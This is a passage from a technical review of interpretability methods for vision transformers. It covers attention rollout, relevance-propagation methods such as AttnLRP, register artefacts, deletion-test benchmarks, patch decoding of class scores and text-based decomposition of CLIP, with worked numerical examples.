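Attention weights show how a head matches tokens. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted each head's queries and keys together in *AttentionViz* and found ViT heads that group patches by hue and brightness. A high weight in such a head means that two patches have similar colours, but the colour may not affect the class score. Mondal and Jagtap describe an experiment on language models in which Jain and Wallace (2019) constructed alternative attention weights that favoured entirely different words,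 and the models' outputs hardly changed. If two very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same output, it is hard to regard either as the reason for the prediction.

By layer 12, a patch's token also contains information from many other patches, so a high attention weight on it may have little to do with that patch's pixels. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) measured this problem in a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, Abnar and Zuidema blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

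They proposed attention rollout, which traces attention back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one table A, averages that table with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the results across layers:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

rollout = Â₁₂ · Â₁₁ · … · Â₁

Take a network with two layers and only two tokens, the class token and one patch, and let both layers have the same attention table:

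A = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]]

Averaging with the identity gives Â = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]], and multiplying Â by itself gives [[0.66, 0.34], [0.17, 0.83]]. The top row belongs to the class token, so the patch's score is 0.34. This score is the sum over two paths. Information from the patch can move to the class token in layer 1 and stay there (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), or stay in the patch token in layer 1 and move to the class token in layer 2 (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18).

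The identity matrix represents the residual stream, and weighting it equally with attention is a convention. In a real layer, the attention output may be much smaller or larger than the token it is added to. Without the identity matrix, the patch would score 0.56 instead of 0.34.

In the text model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema found little benefit in a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They also warn that a mask hiding later tokens biases rollout towards the start of the sequence, which in iGPT would be the top of the image.

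Rollout uses only attention weights. It omits the value vectors, so a patch gets the same score whether a head copies a long vector from it or one close to zero. It also omits the MLP blocks, which can amplify, cancel or reverse what attention brings in. The formula does not depend on the class either, so an image gets the same map for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads across tokens, not as an explanation of predictions.

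### Weighting attention by its effect on a class

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) keeps the multiplication across layers but changes the tables being multiplied. The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it.

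Chefer and colleagues assign a relevance of 1 to the class they want to explain. At each linear layer, including the two in every MLP block, they divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each input contributes. An input's contribution is its value times the connecting weight, and inputs with negative contributions receive no relevance. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The researchers select contributions by sign because GELU, unlike ReLU, can produce negative activations.

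Residual connections can produce proportional shares so large that the calculation becomes unstable. For example, if a connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, the shares are also 1,000 and −999. The method therefore rescales the shares at these connections so that each lies between zero and the total, which here gives about 0.5 to both. This keeps the calculation stable but hides that one input reduced the output.

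For each attention table, the method multiplies the relevance R of every weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It then sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the Ā tables across layers and taking the class token's row gives the final map. The gradient makes the map specific to a class, so a photograph with two objects yields a different map for each. Relevance passes back through the MLP blocks, but the method reads it at the softmax output, so the map reflects which attention weights mattered and leaves out the queries and keys that produced them.

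Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-Base by masking the pixels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from most to least relevant and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area is better, because accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and raw attention 24.0. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, so that a higher area was better, the scores were 54.2, 53.1 and 45.6, in the same order.

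The lead over rollout is small for a method that adds the class, the values and the MLP blocks. One likely reason is that most ImageNet photographs have a single main object, so a map that ignores the class usually highlights the right object. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) supports this explanation. It removed the 196 patches one at a time in both orders and subtracted one area from the other. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and an LRP method 0.34. On a two-class set of images from PASCAL VOC, another photograph collection, rollout scored 0.15 and the LRP method 0.40. BiCAM, the method that *What Helps—and What Hurts* proposes, also keeps the evidence against a class, which Chefer and colleagues discard. It scored 0.38 on ImageNet and 0.46 on the PASCAL VOC set.

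### Carrying relevance through every operation

LRP is supposed to conserve relevance, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the class score. When it does, the map shows each patch's share of the score as well as ranking the patches. Conservation is difficult to achieve in transformers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, attributed unreliable explanations to attention heads and layer normalisation. Their solution, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

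*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for each operation in the network. The GELU function has one input and one output, so all of a neuron's relevance passes from its activation to its pre-activation. The rule for the preceding linear layer then divides this relevance among the token's 768 coordinates in proportion to their contributions.

LRP's rule is one possible convention for dividing a neuron's activation among its inputs. If two features each add 1 to a pre-activation that starts at −1, LRP gives each feature the neuron's full relevance R, regardless of order, and gives the starting value −R.

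Proportional shares become erratic when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and they receive 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. Over 12 layers, this produces a very noisy map. For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues therefore use the γ-rule, which increases the positive weights before computing the shares. If both inputs are positive and the increase is 25%, the contributions become 6.25 and −4.9, and the shares shrink to 4.6 and −3.6.

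Attention requires two more rules. When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, each of the two receives half of the relevance. The half that goes to the attention weight must then pass through the softmax:

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ · sum of all R′)

Here xᵢ is a score before the softmax, sᵢ is the resulting weight, and R′ᵢ is the relevance arriving at that weight. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the larger weight receives all the relevance, a total of 1. Its score then receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the other score receives nothing. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.76 to a constant term, reasoning that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

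They compared the methods on ViT-B/16 by removing patches in both orders and measuring the area between the two curves:

| Method | Treatment of the MLP blocks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 0.01 |
| Attention rollout | Leaves them out | 1.31 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Through the gradient only | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | Proportional shares | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP | Observes only inputs and outputs | 4.71 |
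| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | Shares that favour positive weights | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | Shares that favour positive weights | 6.19 |

Gradient-weighted rollout is a later simplification of Chefer and colleagues' method. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to masked copies of the image, much like Mehdi and Tiwary's method. KernelSHAP did better than most methods that have access to the network's internals.

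Most of the improvement in the table comes from changing the rule for linear layers, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. The new rules for attention added only 0.13. In ViT, the way a method divides relevance within linear layers apparently matters far more than the way it treats the softmax. Many of these linear layers are in the MLP blocks. However, the γ-rule was chosen because it reduces noise, and no theory determines how large γ should be.

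### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods also lose relevance by ignoring the position vectors. Part of the class score may depend on where a patch is rather than what it contains, so their method gives position its own relevance.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) also criticized the loss of relevance in the softmax. It found that AttnLRP's attention rule retained only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for the CP-LRP rule, and therefore adopted CP-LRP's. But CP-LRP retains more because it treats attention weights as constants, so its map covers less of the computation and cannot explain why a head attended to one patch and not another. On ViT-B, AttnLRP's rule also placed the relevance on the object more reliably.

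HiLRP was designed mainly to extend LRP to ViT variants that restrict attention to windows, merge patches between layers or replace the softmax. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five such models without adding new rules, the relevance at the input summed to zero in four of them and to 3.08 times the class score in the fifth. The maps still looked fine, with the highest-scoring pixel on the object in 80 to 98% of the images. HiLRP avoids both failures, although its pixel scores add up to only 13 to 77% of the class score. On plain ViT-B, its highest-scoring pixel was on the object in 70% of images, compared with 78% for AttnLRP.

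*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a ViT becomes a linear function of the pixels if its attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP gates are held fixed. The gate in an MLP neuron is the factor Φ(h) in GELU, which lies between 0 and 1. DAVE computes all these values for a given image and then treats them as constants, whereas an ordinary gradient would also include the change in the gate. At h = 1, for example, GELU has a slope of 1.08, of which 0.84 is the gate and 0.24 comes from the gate's change. DAVE discards the 0.24 because terms of this kind vary wildly between nearly identical images.

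The resulting map still contains a grid pattern that comes from cutting the image into patches. To remove it, DAVE repeats the calculation for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates each map back and averages them. On ViT-B/16, DAVE's highest-scoring point fell on the object in 60.2% of images, against 58.4% for AttnLRP and 55.0% for Chefer and colleagues' method. On DeiT-III, a ViT of the same size trained with a newer recipe, the figures were 65.8% for DAVE and 53.8% for AttnLRP. However, Chefer and colleagues' method placed more of its total attribution inside the object's bounding box on ViT-B/16, at 80.8% against 78.6% for DAVE. DAVE also improved the maps of B-cos networks, whose architecture provides its own attribution.

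Holding gates fixed has a drawback that these scores don't capture. An MLP neuron detects a feature by opening or closing its gate. If a neuron responds to gravel, the texture matters because it moves the gate from nearly 0 to nearly 1. DAVE accounts for the signal that passes through the open gate but not for the texture's effect on the gate itself. LRP's rule for GELU also holds the gate fixed in effect, because it passes all of a neuron's relevance to its pre-activation.

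Another approach is to trace a prediction back to an intermediate layer instead of to the pixels. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that several attribution methods from language research fail on ViTs because they multiply many small numbers across layers, which leaves a result close to zero. One method did worse on ViT-Base than a random ordering of patches. *SkipPLUS* instead treats the tokens of an intermediate layer as the input and computes a map from there. It repeats this for every layer in the second half of the network and adds up the maps. This improved many methods, including simple ones based on gradients, but it works only if a token halfway through the network still represents its own patch.

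### Bright patches in empty background

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated why attention maps of large ViTs often contain isolated bright spots in areas such as plain sky in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In DINOv2, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long vectors appeared in the middle layers, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. The same artefacts occurred in models trained with captions or class labels.

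Linear probes trained on these tokens were worse than probes trained on ordinary tokens at recovering the patch's position and pixels, but better at identifying the class of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. A bright spot over the sky in an attention map therefore accurately shows where attention went, but it does not mean that the sky influenced the prediction, because the token at that position no longer describes the sky.

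"Vision Transformers Need Registers" fixed this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input during training to give the network a proper place to store information. The registers were ignored at the output. The long vectors disappeared from the patches, and the attention maps became smooth.

Registers require training a new model. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the artefacts to a small set of MLP neurons that fire strongly on these patches. At test time, they added one untrained token and moved the neurons' high activations onto it. This cleaned up the attention maps, much as trained registers do, without changing any weights. The artefacts in attention maps thus originate in the MLP blocks, which rollout leaves out.

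Artefact tokens affect some attribution methods more than others. Raw attention and SkipPLUS treat each token as representing the patch at its position, so they can attribute a prediction to a patch of sky when the evidence came from elsewhere in the image. A method that propagates relevance back to the input can in principle trace the information stored in an artefact token to the patches it came from, if its rules for attention and the MLP blocks are accurate enough.

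### Deleting patches

Most of the scores above come from deletion tests. Researchers rank the patches, remove them from most to least important, and record how quickly the class score or accuracy falls. Then they repeat the test in reverse order, which should preserve the prediction for as long as possible. A map that identifies the evidence produces a large gap between the two curves.

The standard objection is that the class score may fall because a photograph with half its patches blacked out looks unlike anything in the training data, and not because evidence is missing. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the area between the two curves is more robust than either curve alone. Both images have lost the same number of patches at every step, so much of the effect of looking unusual should cancel out. The random order's score of 0.01 suggests that it does. However,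 the effect may still depend on which patches are removed. Following a smooth map removes one compact region, while following a noisy map removes scattered squares, and a network may react differently to the two.

Because a ViT accepts any number of tokens, Mehri and colleagues left the deleted patches out of the sequence instead of painting over them, and kept the correct position vectors for the others. This avoids black squares, although a network trained on complete images may still respond unusually to a partial one. They also ran an insertion test, which starts without patches and adds the most important ones first. A random order did badly on the deletion test but well on the insertion test, where ViTs could recognise many objects from a scattered selection of patches.

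The results also depend on what replaces a deleted patch. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked attribution methods on a ViT with nine different fill-ins, using 6,000 explanations. Under deletion, the ranking changed so much with the fill-in that it judged the test unreliable. Insertion was only slightly more stable. This makes small differences hard to interpret. AttnLRP's lead of 0.13 over CP-LRP is larger than the reported error of 0.02, but that error does not include the effect of changing the fill-in. The gap between AttnLRP and rollout, 6.19 against 1.31, is much more reliable.

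Some tests do not distinguish between methods. Faithfulness Correlation masks selected regions and checks whether the drop in the class score matches the attributions. In HiLRP's benchmark of 14 earlier methods on 10 networks, every average score lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness, since masking one region barely changes the prediction. Deletion curves may avoid the problem because they keep removing regions until most of the image is gone.

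### Outlines, random weights and people

Other tests compare a map with an outline or box that someone has drawn around the object. They are easy to run, but they are valid only if the network uses the object. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, an accurate map will highlight the snow and fail the test.

ImageNet also makes these tests too easy, since its objects tend to be large and central. Nishankar and colleagues found that a control that ignores the image and always highlights the centre beat every real method on two common measures of overlap. A companion benchmark by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that method rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Rollout's maps were very stable when the input changed slightly but located objects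 poorly, so stability alone does not show that an explanation is good.

A more basic test is to replace the trained weights with random ones. If the map looks the same afterwards, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods for convolutional networks fail this test and in effect trace the edges in the image. HiLRP's maps depend on the learned weights. Rollout's do too, at least to some extent, since *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* reports different patterns for trained and randomly initialised transformers. Passing this test shows only that the weights affect the map.

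None of these tests involves a person using the map. Even the "human interpretability" score in *SkipPLUS* measures overlap with object outlines. Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine learning researchers before building their tool, and one hoped that attention maps would reveal when a model gets the right answer by relying on the wrong thing. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues showed people heat maps and other explanations from convolutional networks. The explanations led participants to trust even incorrect predictions, and did not help them enough to tell these from correct ones.

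### What a perfect heat map would leave out

An ideal attribution method would pass every test and produce scores that add up exactly to the class score. Shapley values are a common choice for this ideal, and Nishankar and colleagues use them as a reference for judging maps. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the class score when that patch is added to the image, taken over all possible orders of adding the patches.

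Suppose a class score depends on just two patches, one over each lens of a pair of glasses. In one network, the score is 10 if both lenses are visible and 0 otherwise. In another, it is 10 if at least one lens is visible and 0 otherwise. When the patches are added one at a time, the second patch raises the score by 10 in the first network, and the first patch does so in the second network. Averaged over both orders, each patch has a Shapley value of 5 in either network, so the two networks have identical maps. Yet covering one lens would reduce the first network's score to 0 and leave the second's at 10.

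The map also wouldn't show what the network detects in a patch, and neither did Mehdi and Tiwary's three patches. Separate maps for each class, including those from patch decoding, don't show this either, because they still only assign numbers to places in the image.

AttnLRP also computes relevance for neurons inside the model, which Achtibat and colleagues used to try to explain what individual neurons represent. They gave the language model Phi-1.5 the beginning of a sentence about where ice bears live, and it continued with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified neuron 3948 in the MLP block of layer 17 as relevant, but it doesn't show what a neuron represents. They therefore collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated the neuron most, which were about cold temperatures, and compared its output vector with the model's vocabulary, where "freezing" and "Arctic" ranked highly. When they switched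 the neuron off and strongly activated another one related to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

The same procedure would only partly work on ViT-B/16. AttnLRP can rank the model's MLP neurons for a given photograph, and one can look up the images that activate those neurons most, but the comparison with a vocabulary would have to use class names instead.

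## Reading intermediate states as class scores or text

In a ViT, class names can describe whole tokens as well as neurons. Every token in ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers at every layer, as many as the classification head expects. One can therefore apply the head to a patch token, or to the class token halfway through the network, and read the result as class scores. Applying the head to patch tokens is called patch decoding. It adapts the "logit lens", which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 to read the intermediate states of language models as words.

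### Decoding patch tokens

The head of a fine-tuned ViT is essentially a matrix E with one row of 768 weights for each class. For the token x of some patch after some layer, patch decoding computes

p = Ex

and the 1,000 entries of p are the scores for ImageNet's classes. Each row of E acts as a prototype of its class, and a score is high if the token points in the direction of that prototype. Nothing has to be trained, but training applied E only to the final class token, so there is no guarantee that the scores for other tokens mean anything.

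Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tested whether they do. They decoded seven ViT variants on five photographs from each class of ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. Their identifiability score for a token is

r = 1 − k / C

where C is the number of classes and k is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one. A token that ranks the correct class first gets 1, and one that ranks it third out of 1,000 gets 0.998.

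In the last layer, 60.73% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32 had a score of exactly 1, as did 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and 72.58% in ViT-L/16. Random guessing would give this score to one token in 1,000. Average scores rose from layer to layer in all seven models. In ViT-B/32, 95.58% of photographs had at least one patch that ranked the correct class first, although the model classified only 81.71% correctly. Some misclassified photographs therefore had a patch that ranked the correct class first, but each photograph has many patches, and only one had to be right for the photograph to count.

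Most of the models never use the final-layer patch tokens that these percentages describe, because they classify the image from the class token alone. The exception is a variant that classifies from the average of its patch tokens. It had the lowest rate, 52.09%, perhaps because only the average has to match the correct class.

To find out where the class information comes from, Vilas and colleagues set all attention weights between different patches of ViT-B/32 to zero. The share of patches whose top-scoring class was correct fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token instead left the share unchanged. So a patch needs information from other patches to represent the class, but not from the class token. The drop to 0.12% may overstate this need somewhat, since the network was trained with attention between patches.

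A decoded score therefore depends on more than the pixels in its patch. The class could be decoded earlier and more often from patches on the object than from background patches, but in deep layers both gave good results. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, the correct class still ranked first for 38.68% of background patches, down from 56.24%. Removing the background lowered the rate for object patches from 71.91% to 44.70%. The class prototypes apparently include typical surroundings, so a high score for "zebra" on a patch of grass could reflect stripes elsewhere in the image or the grass itself.

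### Comparison with linear probes

Linear probes can also recover classes from intermediate tokens. Vilas and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and token position of ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class. In some layers, the probes identified the correct class more accurately than patch decoding did. But when the researchers removed patches in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision.

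Patch decoding is limited to the directions in E, which the network uses at least at the end, whereas a probe may rely on directions that the network does not use. Patch decoding is therefore less flexible and can miss information that an intermediate layer stores in another form.

Vilas and colleagues ranked patches using the decoded class token rather than using the decoded patch scores directly. They decoded the token in each layer and calculated how much its score for the chosen class would improve with more attention to each patch. Adding up these gradients over heads and layers gives a heat map. In deletion tests on ViT-B/32, the map did slightly worse than Chefer and colleagues' method. Its area was 83.63% against 84.54% when the least important patches were removed first (higher is better), and 41.28% against 39.29% when the most important were removed first (lower is better). Its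 advantage is that it can also be computed for a single layer or head.

Researchers can also decode the class token to compare two versions of a model. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. After fine-tuning, the correct class ranked first in an earlier layer, and its probability began to exceed the original model's in the middle-to-late layers. This suggests where the improvement happens, but fine-tuning might also have moved the intermediate states closer to the directions in E without the network recognising the object any earlier. The layer comparison also leaves out photographs for which a model never ranked the correct class first, so the two models may not have been compared on the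 same images.

### MLP weights as keys and values

Patch decoding works on weights as well as tokens. If we view an MLP block as a memory, each neuron has a key (its column of W_in), which detects a pattern in the token, and a value (its row of W_out), which the neuron then adds to the token. A value has 768 numbers, as a token does, so multiplying it by E shows which classes it pushes the token towards.

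Vilas and colleagues found values in layer 11 that favour groups of related classes:

| Model | Value | Classes it favours most |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 4 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
| ViT-B/32 | 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
| ViT-B/32 | 33 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
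| ViT-B/16 | 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

They picked these examples by hand. Some of the order may also come from E, because if its rows for two kinds of spider are similar, any value that favours one will favour the other. The catamaran among the rodents could be a second meaning of the neuron or an accident of the projection.

In deep layers, most classes matched one of the values more closely than in a network with random weights, and the best matches were closer in MLP blocks than in attention blocks. The MLP blocks pushed tokens towards the correct class most strongly in the penultimate layers. This is probably because, in a 12-layer model, the MLP block of layer 11 is the last one whose changes to the patches can affect the prediction. In the variant that averages its patch tokens, the MLP block of layer 12 can still affect the prediction, and the MLP blocks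 had the most influence in that layer.

Vilas and colleagues also examined how many neurons determine a block's output. For each token, they took the five neurons with the highest activations and noted which class each neuron's value favoured most. In the penultimate MLP blocks, the class favoured by the block's total output matched one of these five classes in 50 to 70% of cases, which is a lot for five neurons out of 3,072. In the other cases, it matched none of them, so the output depended on the combined values of many neurons. The most active neurons favoured the correct class more often in photographs that the model classified correctly, but Vilas and colleagues did not switch these neurons off to test whether they caused the correct predictions.

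They left the keys uninterpreted. In many language models, a single matrix converts words into vectors at the input and vectors back into words at the output, so we can compare both keys and values with words. A ViT, by contrast, starts from pixels and ends with classes, and the keys in layer 11 respond to states that are no longer pixels and need not resemble class prototypes. For the neuron with value 4, we know it pushes a token towards rackets and balls, but not whether it responds to a round shape, a net, a tennis court or some combination of these.

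### Maps that highlight the background

Patch decoding is most useful for showing where an object is in an image. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested dozens of models and found that decoding every patch for a class, such as "elephant", often fails to highlight the object.

For each image, they averaged the decoded scores for the correct class over the patches on the object (S_obj) and over the background patches (S_bg). Their measure A is the share of images where S_obj exceeds S_bg. They call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. CLIP has no class matrix, so they projected each of its patch tokens into the space shared by images and texts and compared it with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. In most models they decoded the penultimate layer, because training does not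 directly constrain the last layer's patch tokens.

| Model | A | Accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | not reported |

DeiT models are ViTs trained with a different procedure. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. The two ViT-B/16 models in the table have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, yet their maps are nearly always opposite. Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two were in between. All 41 models trained on images and captions were inverted.

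Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The inversion persisted when they compared only the tokens' directions, not their lengths. Registers, the extra tokens that remove long vectors from background patches, did not determine whether a model was aligned. Each model also stayed in the same category when they decoded the last layer, although A for CLIP-B/16 rose from 2.0% to 14.3%. To check whether CLIP's loss was responsible, they trained a model with the same architecture but with SigLIP's loss, which scores each image-caption pair separately. That model was also inverted, with an A of 22.5%.

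The results are consistent with those of Vilas and colleagues, who mostly tested standard ViTs. The standard versions of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 all had an A of about 98%. But Vilas and colleagues' findings may not hold for another model, even one with the same architecture. An auditor who decoded DeiT-S/16 for the class "husky" might see the snow highlighted and conclude that the model relies on snow, but the map would probably look like this even if it didn't.

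A is limited because it counts how often the object outscores the background but not by how much, and it averages over classes. In the penultimate layer of DINOv2-L/14, images of animals gave inverted maps, while other images had no clear tendency. In the last layer, the animals had no clear tendency and the other images were aligned. The model's overall score of 63.5%, measured in the last layer, places it among the "unexplainable" models even though its maps follow a pattern for some images.

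### Experiments on artificial images

To find out what makes maps aligned or inverted, Schaffer and colleagues trained small ViTs on artificial images. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise, with an "object" of 8 by 8 pixels at a random position. The object's pixels came from a distribution that depended on its class. The networks had 12 layers and used 100 patches per image, with tokens of 24 numbers. Of the settings the researchers changed, the most important was how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background noise.

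Classifiers tended to be aligned when the background noise was stronger than the object and inverted when it was weaker. When the two were about equal, there was usually no clear tendency. Networks trained on pairs, as CLIP is, tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned when object and background were about equal. Networks trained on the same task performed similarly well whatever their maps looked like.

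These were only tendencies. In one configuration of the CLIP-like networks, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable network. The artificial images are too simple for these results to explain why most real classifiers are aligned and CLIP is not, but the results show that neither the architecture nor the task determines the outcome.

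### One optimal rule with opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that training to the lowest possible loss does not guarantee an aligned map. Their toy transformer classifies a row of N numbers, where one number is the object and the rest are noise. It has one attention block and a head, but no MLP block.

For a given class, let eₙ be the evidence in patch n, which is large if the number at that position looks more like an object of this class than like noise. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all patches,

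v = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N

and gives the class a score of log(v) + β, where β is a constant that depends on the class. The toy network computes this sum with attention. Each patch token stores its own eₙ, and every token attends equally to all tokens. The value matrix multiplies what it passes on by a number α, so attention adds αv to every token. The head divides by α before taking the logarithm.

The class token starts with no evidence of its own, so it contains αv, and the head turns this into log(v) + β for any α. A patch token contains αv plus its own eₙ, so its decoded score is

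log(v + eₙ/α) + β

If α is positive, more evidence in a patch raises its decoded score. If α is negative, more evidence lowers it. (The proof covers negative values of −1 and below, for which the logarithm is always defined.) Take three patches with evidence 8 for the object and 1 for each background patch, so that v = 10, and ignore β:

| α | Class token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
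| 1 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.40 |
| −1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.30 |

All three networks make the same predictions with the same confidence, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. But one network's map is aligned, another's is inverted and the third's is almost blank. Noise can resemble the object by chance, so the theorem states the aligned and inverted results as averages over images.

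The toy network is far simpler than a ViT. Its tokens need at least one more coordinate than there are classes, whereas ViT-B/16 has 768 coordinates for 1,000 classes. Its head also contains a logarithm, unlike a ViT's, although Schaffer and colleagues show that removing the logarithm changes neither the predicted class nor the type of map. The proof rules out the argument that an accurate transformer must have aligned maps, but it doesn't predict which solution training will find.

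In all three networks in the example, the object patch supplies most of the evidence, 8 out of 10. Decoding its token obscures this because the token also holds the sum that attention added to it. Decoding only what each patch sends to the class token would rank the object patch first for every α.

### Splitting CLIP's output into contributions

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, decode contributions of this kind in CLIP. The residual stream makes the final class token a sum, so the image's vector in the space shared with texts is also a sum:

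output = P · (starting class token) + sum over layers of P · (attention output) + sum over layers of P · (MLP output)

As before, P projects into the shared space, and the formula leaves out normalisation. Each attention output is a sum over heads and patches, so one can calculate, for example, what patch 80 contributed through head 5 of layer 22 and compare this vector with the embedding of any text. These direct contributions exclude any effects through later layers.

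Adding up each patch's contributions over all heads gives a map for any text. On 4,276 ImageNet images with outlines, such maps correctly labelled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 69.2% for Chefer and colleagues' method. Gandelsman and colleagues used models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, while Schaffer and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models have inverted maps under patch decoding. The two results are compatible because, as in the toy network, a patch on a dog can add evidence for "dog" to the class token even though its own token, taken as a whole, is less similar to the word "dog" than the background is.

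### Labelling attention heads with text

Replacing all attention outputs before the last four layers with their averages barely changed the accuracy of these models, so Gandelsman and colleagues concentrated on the heads in those four layers, of which ViT-L/14 has 64. To label a head, their algorithm TextSpan starts with a pool of 3,498 image descriptions generated with ChatGPT. It records the head's contributions for many images and picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in them. It then removes this direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search.

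For one head in layer 22, the leading descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which suggests that it deals with shapes. Other heads seemed to specialise in colours, textures, locations or the number of objects. The researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 descriptions could express and replaced all other components' contributions with averages. ViT-L/14 still classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly, against 75.25% for the full model. Accuracy was lower when they used random directions instead of descriptions. This experiment tests whether the descriptions together preserve the information, but not whether a label such as "shapes" is right for a particular head.

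A better test of the labels is to use them to change the model's behaviour. The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies birds whose background doesn't match their type. Gandelsman and colleagues took all the heads they had labelled as dealing with location and replaced their contributions with averages. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials, so the labels helped, but part of the gain did not depend on them. In the larger ViT-H/14, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

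Not every head has a clear role. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) scores how well a head's top five descriptions fit a single concept. A head labelled "People" gets the full 5 points, while one labelled "Professions" gets at most 1 because its descriptions include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and a leg. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a role only in combination.

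### ViTs without a text encoder

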